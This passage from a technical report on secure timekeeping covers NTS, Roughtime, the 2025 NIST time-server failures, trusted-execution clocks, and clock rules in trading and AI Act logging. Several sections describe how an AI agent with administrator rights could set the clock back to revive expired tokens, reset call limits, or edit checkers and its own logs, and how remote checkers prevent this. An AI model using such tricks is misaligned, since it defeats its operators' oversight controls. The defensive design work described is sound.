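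NTS cannot supply this kind of evidence. The client holds the same keys as the server, so it could have written the reply itself, and a third party has no reason to believe that the server sent it. In IETF's *Roughtime* (2026), the record of the vote on the draft, Éric Vyncke asked for a justification of the draft's claim that widely deployed protocols lack a way to observe whether servers behave correctly. The shared keys would be one justification in the case of NTS.

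The IESG, the steering group that approves IETF documents, accepted Roughtime as an Experimental RFC on 17 March 2026, and at the end of that month the text was with the RFC's editors. An email forwarding the IESG's *Document Action* (2026) gave Roughtime's accuracy as about ten seconds, which is enough for checking certificates. A machine could therefore use Roughtime to get its first date and NTS after that. The reports of contradictions are useful only if somebody collects them and stops using the servers at fault.

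Khronos addresses a different weakness, the small number of servers that most clients consult. It runs beside an ordinary NTP client as a watchdog and requires no changes to servers. Khronos estimates the time from many more servers than the client uses, and its estimate replaces the client's if the two differ too much. The IETF published it in 2024 as RFC 9523, which is informational, not a standard. Khronos complements NTS, which protects the messages from one server, by limiting the harm that one verified but wrong server can do.

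### Drafts for NTPv5 and the Precision Time Protocol

NTPv5, a new version of NTP, was still a working-group draft in 2025. It would keep only the client-server mode, the mode NTS protects, and drop broadcast and the others. Replies would include the timescale they use, so a client could tell ordinary UTC from time in which the server has spread a leap second over several hours. The draft leaves authentication to NTS or shared keys, so NTPv5 would not by itself make time more trustworthy.

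The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) keeps clocks within a microsecond of one another in phone networks, power grids and vehicles. It is harder to secure than NTP because, to reach that precision, switches along the route must change messages the sender has already authenticated, adding to each the time it spent inside them. The 2019 edition of PTP defined a field for authentication codes but did not specify how devices should get their keys. A draft called NTS4PTP, also unfinished in 2025, would distribute the keys through a key server based on NTS. Devices that receive the same broadcast would share one key, so any of them could forge a message to the rest.

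A third draft proposed sending NTP messages over QUIC, an encrypted transport protocol. APNIC Labs saw no advantage over NTS except that the time values would be hidden, and worried that the extra processing would make the time less accurate. The draft expired in February 2026.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

More than five years after NTS was published, Ruben Nijveld wrote that it had "seen very little adoption so far" in *Securing time with NTS*, the summary of a talk at FOSDEM 2026, a free-software conference. Nijveld has an interest in wider use because he works for the Trifecta Tech Foundation, which develops an NTS client called ntpd-rs. Nijveld's slides, *Could you tell me the time?*, list three full NTP clients that support NTS: Chrony, NTPsec and ntpd-rs. He knew of no SNTP client that did. Konjerla and colleagues had found that the default clients of Windows and macOS were based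 on SNTP, so if Nijveld is right, neither system checks who sent the time unless someone installs other software. Work to add NTS to timesyncd was still under way.

The NTP Pool is another obstacle because it gives out the addresses of about 5,000 volunteer servers under one name. With NTS, each server would need a certificate proving that it owns the name the client asked for. The pool could obtain thousands of certificates for the same name or share one certificate among all the volunteers, but then any volunteer could impersonate any other.

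Nijveld described two alternatives. In one, the pool handles the key exchange itself. Existing NTS clients would work unchanged, but the volunteers would need new software and the pool would carry a heavier load. In the other, the pool's directory refers each client to a particular server, which presents a certificate in its own name. This needs new client software and DNSSEC, without which an attacker could falsify the referral. DNSSEC signatures expire, so a machine with the wrong date might be unable to verify the referral to the server that would correct it.

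Venhoek (2026) develops the first option in *NTS extensions for enabling pools*. The client opens a TLS connection to the pool, and the pool opens another to a time server. The pool passes the client's keys to that server, which creates the cookies, and the client then gets the time from the server directly. A client can also name servers it already uses, so that the pool gives it different ones.

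The pool therefore knows the client's keys. Venhoek considers the added risk small, because a dishonest pool could always have sent clients to its own servers. The volunteers can't read or forge one another's traffic. The pool needs its own trusted clock to check whether the volunteers' certificates are still valid. The working group intends the document to be experimental, and this version was valid only until 21 September 2026. A test pool is running, though Nijveld calls it "highly experimental". None of this would stop the attack that Perry and colleagues described, in which the volunteers themselves are malicious, because their false times would arrive with correct codes.

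Ubuntu avoided the problem because Canonical, the company behind it, runs its own time servers. Since version 25.10, released in October 2025, Ubuntu has installed Chrony and configured it to use four of Canonical's server names with NTS. Canonical limited the change to new installations at first because the key exchange uses an extra network port, and a firewall that blocked it could stop an upgraded machine from synchronizing at all (Märdian, 2025, *Install time-daemon with NTS support by default*).

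Ubuntu's default protects against impostors, but one company runs all its authenticated sources, so a fault there could affect several of the client's servers at once. Chrony on Ubuntu also accepts time servers supplied by the local network when a machine connects, and these may be unauthenticated. The configuration marks the NTS servers as preferred, and an administrator can disable the network-supplied ones. An operator who runs an agent's harness on Ubuntu should check this setting before assuming that the harness's time is authenticated.

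In 2026 Canonical announced in Ubuntu's *Ntpd-rs* that it would replace Chrony with ntpd-rs, and aimed to make it the default in version 27.04. One reader objected that NTS defended against an imaginary threat, because an attacker who could intercept time messages could just as well block them, and people would soon notice a wrong clock by looking at a watch. But an attacker who forges messages can set a clock to any date, whereas blocking them only lets it drift. Checking a watch is a reasonable safeguard for a desktop computer, but a much weaker one for a server that nobody looks at. Another reader asked how a Raspberry Pi, a small computer sold without a clock battery, would manage its first connection, and proposed Roughtime. Canonical replied that it had the problem in mind.

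Some public time services have also adopted NTS, including a Swedish one that APNIC Labs mentions. NIST's servers do not yet support it, according to the agency's page on authenticated time, updated in September 2026. NIST writes there that the volume of traffic complicates the work.

### Gaithersburg, 6 December 2025

All the internet time servers at NIST's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, took their time from a single caesium clock. At about 21:13 UTC on Saturday 6 December 2025, the clock failed and its time stepped by about −10 ms. *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus* (Sherman, 2025), a notice by the head of NIST's time distribution group, describes the event. dpcx's *NIST Gaithersburg Atomic Clock Failure Causes -10ms Time Step* has a fuller copy of the server list, with six public servers and ntp-d, which serves registered users with shared keys.

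One public server had shut down for unexplained reasons. Another, time-f-g, detected the step and stopped serving time. The other five continued because a 10 ms step was too small to trigger their automatic fault response. NIST had introduced time-f-g only a month earlier, and Sherman's *New experimental NTP server time-f-g.nist.gov available* (2025) says it used different hardware and software. These differences probably explain why it alone failed closed.

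Sherman deliberately left the five servers running. Some users need high precision, but many more need only the approximate time and would have problems if the servers went offline. He planned to switch the servers off if the error grew much larger, and to replace the clock on 9 December.

The authentication on ntp-d worked. NIST promises its registered users "cryptographic assurance that when you ask for NIST time, you get NIST time", and they did get NIST's time from Gaithersburg, but it was 10 ms wrong. NTS would not have helped, because it relies on the same principle as the shared keys and differs mainly in how the two sides obtain the keys. Comparing several Gaithersburg servers would not have revealed the error either, because those still running all followed the same clock and so agreed with each other.

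### Boulder, 17 to 21 December 2025

NIST calculates official time at its campus in Boulder, Colorado, from a weighted average of 16 atomic clocks. The campus lost power at about 22:23 UTC on 17 December, after high winds damaged power lines in the area and the power company shut off others to prevent wildfires. Standby generators took over, so the outage did not immediately affect the time.

The generator that supplied the main distribution equipment failed after running continuously for two days. On 19 December, Sherman (2025) told users in *Primary time scale failure at NIST Boulder campus* that the Boulder servers no longer had an accurate reference. The affected servers again included an authenticated one, ntp-b. The servers were still answering, and Sherman said he would try to disable them to keep them from giving out the wrong time. But the site was closed to all but emergency staff,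 and his group had lost much of its ability to monitor and control the servers because network equipment had been shut down before an expected loss of cooling.

For a while, then, NIST could not measure how wrong the servers were, and the authentication codes would not have alerted a registered user of ntp-b to this. Batteries kept the clocks running for about two hours without mains or generator power, until staff on the site started a reserve diesel generator. According to Michigan Public's *How a power outage in Colorado caused U.S. official time to be* (2025), some of the clocks lost their connection to the systems that measure and distribute their time.

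Once some monitoring was working again, it showed that the time was stable and had probably drifted by no more than 5 microseconds. Sherman then decided to keep the servers on, as he explained in *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025). NIST later said the time was 4.8 microseconds slow. By 22:24 UTC on 21 December, staff had used a backup system elsewhere on the campus to bring the official time back to within a few nanoseconds of international time.

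### How users learned of the failures

Users learned of both failures from people rather than through NTP. An NTP reply has fields for the server's estimate of its own precision and health, but the Gaithersburg error was below the threshold for a warning. Sherman wrote to NIST's public mailing list, *Internet-time-service*, where the notice about Gaithersburg appeared nearly two days after the clock failed. A web page listed the state of each server, but staff updated it by hand. NIST contacted users of its high-precision services separately. In *NIST station missing data*, Patla (2025) told researchers who use NIST's satellite station that the data for 20 and 21 December did not represent official time.

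Notices on a mailing list or web page do not reach the software that relies on the clock. In *NTP at NIST Boulder has lost power* (2025), a discussion among operators of pool servers, one participant posted the status of a client that was still using a Boulder server. The server's offset was 0.536 ms, between the 0.425 and 0.638 ms of two NIST servers at Fort Collins, which the outage had not affected. An error of five microseconds was far too small to stand out among these differences. Other participants advised taking time from several organisations, not only from several NIST servers. An earlier failure supports that advice. In November 2025, NIST shut down its servers at the University of Colorado because the atomic clock there had also failed.

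The Boulder error is also hard to find in the official record. *NIST Time and Frequency Bulletin* (Rodriguez, 2026) lists the difference between NIST's time and international time every ten days. The difference was −0.2 nanoseconds on 20 December and 2.3 nanoseconds on 30 December. The bulletin repeats that the difference has stayed within 100 nanoseconds since 1994, but NIST reported that it reached about 4,800 nanoseconds between those two dates. The bulletin's claim is presumably based on the regular samples. An auditor who relied on them would miss the two-day fault, much as administrators missed the brief jumps that Secure Time Seeding caused.

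### Why such small errors do not affect expiry

The table below compares each error with the lifetime of a 15-minute token and the drift of an ordinary oscillator that gains or loses 20 parts per million.

| Error | Cause | Share of a 15-minute lifetime | Time for an ordinary clock to drift as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 microseconds | Boulder | 1 part in 190 million | A quarter of a second |
| 10 ms | Gaithersburg | 1 part in 90,000 | 8 minutes |
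| 100 ms | Greatest effect of uneven delay with a 200 ms round trip | 1 part in 9,000 | 83 minutes |
| 500 ms | Greatest effect of uneven delay under the standard limit | 1 part in 1,800 | 7 hours |

A checker that allows one minute of clock skew tolerates an error 6,000 times larger than the 10 ms error at Gaithersburg. Even with no allowance for skew, a checker whose clock was 10 ms slow would accept a token for only 10 ms after it expired.

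The Boulder error was also smaller than the uncertainty of time sent over the public internet, which is typically about a millisecond. Sherman (2025), in *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site*, concluded that the failure had not affected users of the internet service. Geerling (2025), in *NIST was 5 μs off UTC after last week's power cut*, queried one of the Boulder servers from his own computer and got an error bound of 35 ms, about 7,000 times the drift. A client with a bound that wide could not have detected the Gaithersburg step either.

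A 10 ms error can, however, put events in the wrong order in logs. Suppose an agent's machine has the correct time and the gateway's clock is 10 ms slow because it gets its time from Gaithersburg. If a request takes 2 ms to arrive, the logs will show the gateway receiving it 8 ms before the agent sent it. An investigator can avoid this confusion by matching the two entries by request number instead of timestamp.

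## Keeping time on a machine whose operator is not trusted

Network Time Security protects a time message until it reaches the machine. After that, anyone with enough control over the machine can ignore the message and set the clock to a different time. This matters when the machine enforces expiry times and call limits, because its operator, or an agent with the operator's rights, may benefit from a wrong time.

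### Who can set the clock

A computer keeps time with a quartz crystal that drives a hardware counter. The operating system converts the count into a date and time and corrects it using the network. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on clocks, Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) point out that most earlier research looked only at the network.

On an ordinary computer, the administrator can set the clock through the same interface that an NTP client uses. The operating system can also change the stored time directly, as can device drivers, which usually run with the same privileges. If the computer is a virtual machine, it runs on a hypervisor, software that shares one physical machine among several virtual ones. The hypervisor can shift or scale the counter that the virtual machine reads, making its clock run fast or slow without changing anything inside the virtual machine.

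A container normally uses its host's clock, and programs in the container usually lack permission to set it. If the operator grants that permission, a change made in one container affects the host and all its other containers.

Suppose an agent has administrator rights on the machine that checks its token, counts its hourly calls and times its heartbeats. It could change the date to make an expired token valid again or reset the hourly count. A monotonic clock would be harder to falsify, but an administrator can restart the machine or replace parts of the operating system. The agent may not need to change the clock, because an administrator can also edit the checker or delete its records. A better clock therefore helps only if the agent also can't tamper with the checker or its records.

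Software bugs can let a program acquire administrator rights even if it was never granted them. Nasrullah and Anwar list 1,198 vulnerabilities found in the Linux kernel between 2018 and 2023, 549 of them critical, though not all of the 1,198 would have given an attacker these rights.

Aon's *Bypassing EDR through Retrosigned Drivers and System Time Manipulation* reports that ransomware criminals turned back the date on victims' computers so that Windows accepted a malicious driver with an expired certificate. The certificate came from a programme that let outside companies sign drivers. Microsoft had ended the programme in 2021 and all its certificates had expired, but Windows still trusted them in some circumstances.

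Waxman (2026) announced the fix in *Advancing Windows driver security*. From the April 2026 update, Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 by default trust only those of the programme's drivers that are on a list of reputable ones. Windows blocks the others whatever the date, so the control no longer depends on the clock.

According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, Windows observes the computer for 250 hours of use and two or three restarts before the protection starts. If Windows finds a driver that it would have blocked, it begins the observation again, so a computer that regularly loads an old driver may never get the protection. An administrator can also turn the policy off.

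### Why trusted execution protects memory more easily than time

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that runs a program so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine. Remote attestation lets another computer verify what software is running inside. If the checker runs in an enclave, an administrator cannot edit its rules.

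The checker still has to find out the time. A processor can encrypt memory and detect changes to it, which is enough for a stored value that stays correct until the program reads it, but a clock reading is correct only at the moment it is taken. The operating system controls when the enclave runs and carries its messages, so it can pause the enclave or delay a reply. If a signed message giving the time as 12:14 arrives at 12:54, its signature is still valid even though the time is 40 minutes out of date. Anwar and Srivastava concluded in *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time* that trusted execution technologies do not protect the integrity of time.

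Even with a perfect clock, an enclave can approve an action after the token authorizing it has expired. The enclave might read 12:14 and find that the token is valid until 12:15. If the operating system then pauses the enclave for 40 minutes, it approves the action at 12:54. To prevent this, the enclave has to detect any interruption between reading the time and using it. Newer SGX processors have a feature called AEX-Notify that runs some of the enclave's own code after each interruption, but it does not provide the length of the interruption.

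### Intel's trusted time service and TimeSeal

Intel's first solution used a clock outside the main processor. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, a 2017 white paper by Cen and Zhang, describes how an enclave could query the management engine, a separate small processor with a battery-backed clock. Over an encrypted channel, the engine returned the number of seconds since a reference point and an epoch value, which changed if the clock had been reset, for example by a new battery. If the epoch value differed between two readings, the enclave could detect that the interval between them was unreliable.

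Intel's trusted time service for SGX enclaves measured only elapsed time, so an enclave that needed the date had to get it from a remote server. Intel intended the service for offline uses such as enforcing the expiry of a media licence. The operating system still carried the enclave's messages, so it could delay them.

In *Securing Time in Untrusted Operating Systems with TimeSeal* (2019), Anwar, Garcia and colleagues built a finer clock on top of this service. Threads inside the enclave counted between Intel's one-second readings, and using several threads made it harder for the operating system to interfere with the count. TimeSeal had sub-millisecond resolution and kept the error in elapsed time to milliseconds when the operating system attacked it.

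TimeSeal depended on Intel's service, which Intel removed from its Linux software in 2020. *T3E* (Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen, 2023) reports that Intel gave no official reason, and mentions a licensing problem with a driver and the move of SGX to servers as possible explanations. Intel staff have confirmed that servers do not include the management engine the service needed. Intel now says that enclaves on Linux servers cannot get trusted time through SGX, and that some cloud providers use a remote source instead.

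Nasrullah and Anwar also object that TimeSeal and T3E give trusted time only to programs inside the protected area, which encourages people to move more programs into it, including some that could endanger the secrets already there. Anwar helped design TimeSeal. In *Trusted Timing Services with TIMEGUARD*, they propose an alternative that uses secure interrupts to give trusted time to user applications.

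### T3E: limiting the uses of each reading

T3E replaces the management engine with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys, signs statements about the machine and has a clock that only moves forward. The enclave gets the date once from an outside authority and then advances it with signed readings from the TPM. These readings are slow, averaging from 30 to 402 ms on three test machines, depending on the machine and the type of signature.

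The operating system can delay a reading, so the enclave uses each one only a limited number of times and then waits for another. Hamidy and colleagues set the limit as

maximum uses = average time between TPM readings / average time per operation.

With 83 ms between readings and operations that take 1 ms, the limit is 83 operations. A busy service would reach it in less than a tenth of a second, so delayed readings would slow the service and its users might notice. A gateway that handled one request a minute would take 83 minutes to reach it, and could keep accepting an expired token during that time. Hamidy and colleagues acknowledge that the design may not suit lightly used services and suggest adjusting the limit to the load as future work.

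In *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) add that the right limit depends on the code, the workload and the hardware. They also note that a machine's owner can configure a TPM so that its clock runs up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slow extreme, a 15-minute approval would last about 22 minutes. T3E can request a new date if the readings come at unusual intervals, but it must first recognise that an interval is unusual.

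### Triad: three enclaves that correct one another

*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) uses enclaves on three machines in the same local network. Each enclave keeps time with the processor's timestamp counter, which it can read directly on newer SGX hardware. The operating system can alter the counter only while the enclave is interrupted, so after each interruption the enclave stops answering requests and requests the time from another enclave. If all three have been interrupted, it gets the time from an outside time server.

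Interruptions are frequent, and even with a specially configured operating system, the longest stretch without one was about 1.6 seconds. In one sample run, each of the three clocks had an average error below half a millisecond, but the largest single error was 28 ms. Fernandez and colleagues advise that applications treat events within tens of milliseconds of one another as simultaneous.

The design assumes that the attacker wants the service to stay available and that there is an outside time server the attacker does not control. Fernandez and colleagues did not publish tests under attack, and their code was not public, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper. They had to fill some gaps, so the original may behave differently in detail.

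In one implementation of Triad, the clocks drifted by 110 to 210 parts per million without any attack, compared with the 15 that the NTP standard allows. At 110 parts per million, a clock is wrong by nearly ten seconds after a day. Triad measures the counter's speed over periods of about a second, which is too short to measure it accurately or to distinguish a wrong speed from a delayed message.

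An attacker who controlled the operating system on one machine running a Triad enclave could make that machine's clock lose 91 ms or gain 113 ms every second. With interruptions about five minutes apart, the slow clock would fall roughly 30 seconds behind before the next correction. The fast clock did more damage because it affected the other machines. A Triad enclave accepts a later time from another enclave but never an earlier one, so the other machines' clocks jumped forward to match the fast one. Some aircraft GPS receivers have the same weakness.

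The repair came later in 2025. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *TriHaRd*, replaced Triad's short measurements with a longer NTP-style calibration of about 100 seconds. After that, each enclave compares its clock with an outside server about once a minute. The largest offset it may have is

15 parts per million × 64 seconds = 0.96 ms.

Enclaves on different machines check one another's clocks but no longer change them. In a group of 2f + 1 machines, an enclave can serve the time only if f others agree with its clock and it agrees with theirs. In a group of three, it needs this agreement with one other enclave. An enclave also repeats the check at least about every 1.5 seconds, even if nothing has interrupted it, so an attacker gains little by leaving the enclave uninterrupted.

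Without an attack, TriHaRd's clocks stayed within 50 microseconds of the reference on a single server and within 1 ms across several cloud machines, and were available about 99.98% of the time. When an attacker tried to slow one machine's clock without being detected, its error stayed within 130 microseconds, whereas a comparable attack made a Triad clock lose 93 ms every second. The attacked machine was available only 60% of the time, and one whose clock ran fast became unable to serve the time at all. These attacks therefore mostly make TriHaRd refuse requests rather than return a false time, and users are more likely to notice a refusal.

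The cloud machines lacked a processor feature needed for AEX-Notify, so the researchers simulated it, and they ran the attacks only on the single server. The team that found Triad's flaws also designed and tested the repair, so an outside attempt to break it would be stronger evidence. The guarantee also requires a majority of honest machines, so it would not cover an agent with administrator rights on all three.

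### Protected counters in AMD and Intel processors

Newer processors protect the counter for a whole virtual machine. *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (Dadhania, 2023) explains that the hypervisor normally controls how a virtual machine calculates its counter value. AMD's Secure TSC feature prevents a malicious hypervisor from making time appear to run backwards or advance too quickly. Intel's TDX detects such changes and reports an error when the virtual machine resumes.

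*x86/sev*, a set of changes to Linux by Dadhania, added support for the AMD feature in January 2025. A security processor sends the virtual machine its time settings over an encrypted channel, and the hypervisor cannot alter them after launch. If the hypervisor intercepts the instructions that read the counter, Linux shuts the virtual machine down.

The first version kept inaccurate time even without an attacker. Linux calculated time from the counter's nominal frequency, which typically differed from the actual frequency by about 0.2%, as Dadhania explained in a fix that Linux adopted in July 2025. With that error, a clock without outside correction would be off by nearly three minutes after a day and more than 14 minutes after five days. An NTP client's usual gradual correction is too slow to keep up, so the client would have to step the clock repeatedly. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-38508* records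 the fault as a vulnerability and says the company's supported Linux releases never contained the faulty code.

A virtual machine with a protected counter still has to get the date from elsewhere. The counter also protects only against the host. An agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can set the wall clock as easily as on any other computer, and can edit a checker that runs there. Bettinger and colleagues add that the protected area now includes a whole operating system, which is much harder to audit than an enclave.

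### Putting the clock and the check on another machine

The simplest alternative is to keep both the clock and the checker on a machine that the agent cannot administer. Following Intel's advice about remote time sources would move only the clock and leave the decision on the agent's machine, where the operating system can delay the time message. If the checker moves too, it reads its own clock when a request arrives. A request held back for 40 minutes then arrives with a token that is 40 minutes older, and the checker refuses it.

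The other machine must also control something the agent needs, such as the password for a payment service. If that machine only sends a yes or no to a program on the agent's machine, the agent can change the program to ignore the answer.

The added delay is small on a local network. The table combines measurements by Fernandez, Hamidy, Bettinger and their colleagues. The local-network figure is twice the average reading error in the Triad tests, because that error is half the round-trip time.

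| Source of a reading | Time to get it | Who could falsify or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system's clock | 0.07–0.7 microseconds | Administrator, operating system or host |
| TriHaRd, for a program in the same enclave | 0.14–1.4 microseconds | Whoever controls a majority of the machines |
| TPM, as in T3E | 30–402 ms | Operating system, by delay, or the TPM's owner |
| Another machine on a local network | About 0.14 ms | That machine's administrator, or someone on the network, by delay |
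| A public Roughtime server | About 143 ms | The server's operator, or someone on the route, by delay |

If a remote check took as long as a remote clock reading, an agent that made 1,000 tool calls would wait 0.14 seconds in total for a checker on the local network and nearly two and a half minutes for one as far away as the public server. Checking a signature or searching a database would add to both delays. The local delay would hardly matter, since a language model often takes seconds to choose each action.

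Reduced availability is a bigger drawback. Suppose the agent's machine and the checker each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The agent can act only when both are working, which is 99.8% of the time, so the checker adds almost nine hours of downtime a year. A second checker would remove nearly all of that downtime, but the two checkers would need a shared record of calls and used authorizations. If they lost contact, they would have to refuse requests or risk letting the agent use its allowance twice.

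The two machines also have to be under separate control. If one cloud account has administrator rights over both, an agent with access to that account can change either clock. Two virtual machines on the same physical host both depend on that host's operator. The checker also needs a time source that the agent cannot influence.

A remote checker cannot limit what an administrator does locally, such as deleting files on the agent's own machine. The operator has to prevent those actions by withholding administrator rights. For payments, deployments and other actions that already pass through another service, a remote checker is easier to build than a group of enclaves and requires fewer assumptions about the hardware.

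Enclaves are more useful when no separate machine is available or acceptable. A device that works offline, for example, cannot consult one. Bettinger and colleagues give another example, iExec, a marketplace where anyone can rent out a computer to run other people's programs. The computer's owner controls its operating system and may benefit from giving a program the wrong time, so the program needs a way to detect this from inside the enclave.

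## Clock rules for trading algorithms and logging rules for AI

Investigators of an agent's actions usually have to combine logs from several machines, often in different organisations, and each machine timestamps its own entries. Automated trading raised this problem before AI agents did, and financial law now sets how accurate the clocks must be. The EU's AI Act also requires logs but sets no requirement for clock accuracy.

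### Why market regulators limit clock errors

A trader can use orders on one exchange to influence the price on another. To detect this, regulators have to merge the records of both exchanges and of the firms that sent the orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) explains that regulators need to reconstruct every event in an order's life in accurate sequence across several trading venues. A venue may receive several thousand orders a second, so many would have the same timestamp if times were recorded to the nearest second.

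The 2017 regulation applied from 3 January 2018. The European Commission adopted its replacement, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025), in June 2025 and published it in the EU's Official Journal on 3 November. Its clock rules replaced the old ones on 2 March 2026. The change partly tidied up the law, but it also extended the clock rules to firms that publish trade reports and to providers of the consolidated tape, a single feed that combines trading data from many venues.

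### The European limits

Better Regulation's *Compliance with the maximum divergence requirements* (2016) explains that the rules limit both a clock's divergence and its granularity. Maximum divergence is how far the clock may be from UTC, and granularity is how finely it must record the time. A clock that records ten-millionths of a second can still be wrong by a minute.

The table compares the 2017 limits with those in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025).

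| Activity | Maximum divergence from UTC | Granularity until March 2026 | Granularity since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue that takes more than 1 ms to process and acknowledge an order | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Venue that takes 1 ms or less | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 0.1 microseconds |
| High-frequency algorithmic trading by a venue's members | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 0.1 microseconds |
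| Voice trading, negotiated trades, and requests for quotes without algorithmic trading | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| Any other trading by a venue's members | 1 ms until March 2026, no figure since | 1 ms | No figure |

The last row is the most relevant to AI agents. A trading agent that uses a language model may take seconds to choose each action, so it probably wouldn't count as high-frequency trading. Until March 2026, its owner had to keep the clock within 1 ms of UTC. The owner must still synchronize the clock with UTC, but the new table has no row for this kind of trading.

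The omission may be a mistake. ESMA, the EU markets regulator that drafted the rules, said in its December 2024 final report that it had changed its approach only for high-frequency trading. The row appears in a copy of the earlier draft marked up by AFME (2024), a trade association for banks and other financial firms.

Venues and their members must also be able to demonstrate traceability to UTC. They must document how their timing system is designed and works, identify the exact point at which it applies a timestamp, and show that this point stays the same. A timestamp applied when a message reaches the network card can be much earlier than one applied after the message has waited in a queue, even if the clock is perfect. Venues and members must review their compliance at least once a year.

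The regulation does not require authenticated time. It allows firms to take UTC from a satellite system if they correct for any known offset, and an ordinary civilian GPS receiver would qualify. A firm could therefore document its timing system properly and still accept a spoofed date.

### The US limits and the duty to report errors

In the United States, exchanges and brokers report orders and trades to a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Under the CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Alert 2020-02* (2020), updated in March 2025, exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of NIST's time and brokers within 50 milliseconds. The limit is one second for orders handled manually. Firms report times in milliseconds, or in finer units if their trading systems use them, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *2024 Business Clock Survey* (2024).

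*Regulatory Notice 16-23* from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, states that the 50 ms has to cover the error of the time source, the delay in receiving its signal, and the drift of the firm's own clock. If a broker took its time from NIST's Gaithersburg servers while they were 10 ms wrong, that error alone would have used up a fifth of its allowance.

Brokers must report a clock that is off by 100 ms, or one that exceeds the 50 ms limit ten times within 24 hours. Exchanges must report a clock that stays outside their limit for at least a second. Both duties apply only while the system is recording events for the database. The report is due by 8 a.m. on the third trading day afterwards. It lists each time the error exceeded the threshold and how often the firm synchronizes and monitors the clock. Regulators can then treat the affected records with caution. Ordinary logs lack this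 safeguard, although it depends on the firm noticing the error.

### When two records establish an order

Suppose two high-frequency firms in the EU send orders to different venues. Firm A records its order at 10:00:00.000400, and firm B records its own 150 microseconds later, at 10:00:00.000550. If A's clock is 100 microseconds slow and B's is 100 microseconds fast, the true times are 10:00:00.000500 for A and 10:00:00.000450 for B. Firm B's order came first, although both clocks met the legal limit.

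If B had recorded its order 300 microseconds after A's, the same two errors would still leave A first by 100 microseconds. In general, let a and b be the recorded times, E_A and E_B the largest permitted errors, and g the coarser of the two granularities. If the systems round times down, an investigator can be certain that A's order came first when

b − a > E_A + E_B + g.

For these two firms, the gap has to exceed 200.1 microseconds. Two US brokers that record milliseconds need a gap of more than 101 ms. An exchange that takes 1 ms per order could process about 100 orders one after another in that time. A broker's record and an exchange's record need a gap of about 51 ms, nearly all of it due to the broker's limit, which is 500 times looser than the exchange's. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reported doubts about whether the data could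 be accurate with such a difference between the limits.

The formula also shows that the finer European timestamps help little when the records come from two firms. The required gap was 201 microseconds before March 2026, and the change reduced it by less than half a percent. Some opponents of the change similarly argued to ESMA that nobody could order two events at different venues within the same microsecond.

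Finer timestamps help much more within a single venue, where all the records share one clock. A constant error cancels out, and 0.1 microseconds can be enough to separate two events. ESMA noted that major venues already recorded times that finely. Half of the respondents on this point opposed the requirement, mainly because of the cost, while FIA EPTA (2024), which represents trading firms, supported it. The extra digit does not have to appear on the consolidated tape, where ESMA (2026) has confirmed that microsecond timestamps are acceptable.

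Investigators can sometimes tell which event came first without comparing clocks. If both orders go to the same exchange, its records show which arrived first, though not which firm sent its order first. A reply must come later than the message it answers. The limits matter most when timestamps are the only evidence of the sequence.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading or ordinary programming, so most trading and coding agents fall outside these duties.

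Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

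The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. The log must show the date and time each use started and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

None of these articles sets a maximum clock error, a granularity or a source of time. Suppose a court allows the police to use a face-recognition system until 16:00, and they use it from 15:55 to 16:05. If the system's clock is ten minutes slow, the log will show a session from 15:45 to 15:55. The log will contain the start and end times that the Act requires, and the length of the session will be correct, but it won't show that five minutes of use were unauthorised.

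Article 12 does require logging that makes the system's operation traceable to a degree appropriate to its purpose. A regulator could argue that a log with such an error fails this test, but a provider cannot derive a limit in seconds from the test. Technical standards could set a limit instead. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have been drafting a standard for AI system logging (24970), and European bodies have been preparing standards to support the Act. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has officially listed for this purpose is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

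As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the uses on its high-risk list from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A provider has to check the amended law before relying on either pair of dates.

### Signed timestamps from a third party

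Whoever keeps a log can often change it, and some coding agents can rewrite their own transcripts. A timestamp from an independent organisation makes later changes detectable. RFC 3161, which the IETF published in 2001, defines the usual method. The operator's software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the log, and sends only the hash to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the result and returns it as a token. If anyone later changes the log, its hash will no longer match the one in the token.

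EU law gives extra legal weight to some of these tokens, called qualified timestamps. They must come from a supervised provider and use an accurate time source linked to UTC. Courts presume that their date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since, unless someone proves otherwise. The European standard for time-stamping authorities includes a best-practice policy with an accuracy of one second or better. European law therefore sets clock requirements for timestamps that an operator may choose to buy, but not for the logs that the AI Act requires.

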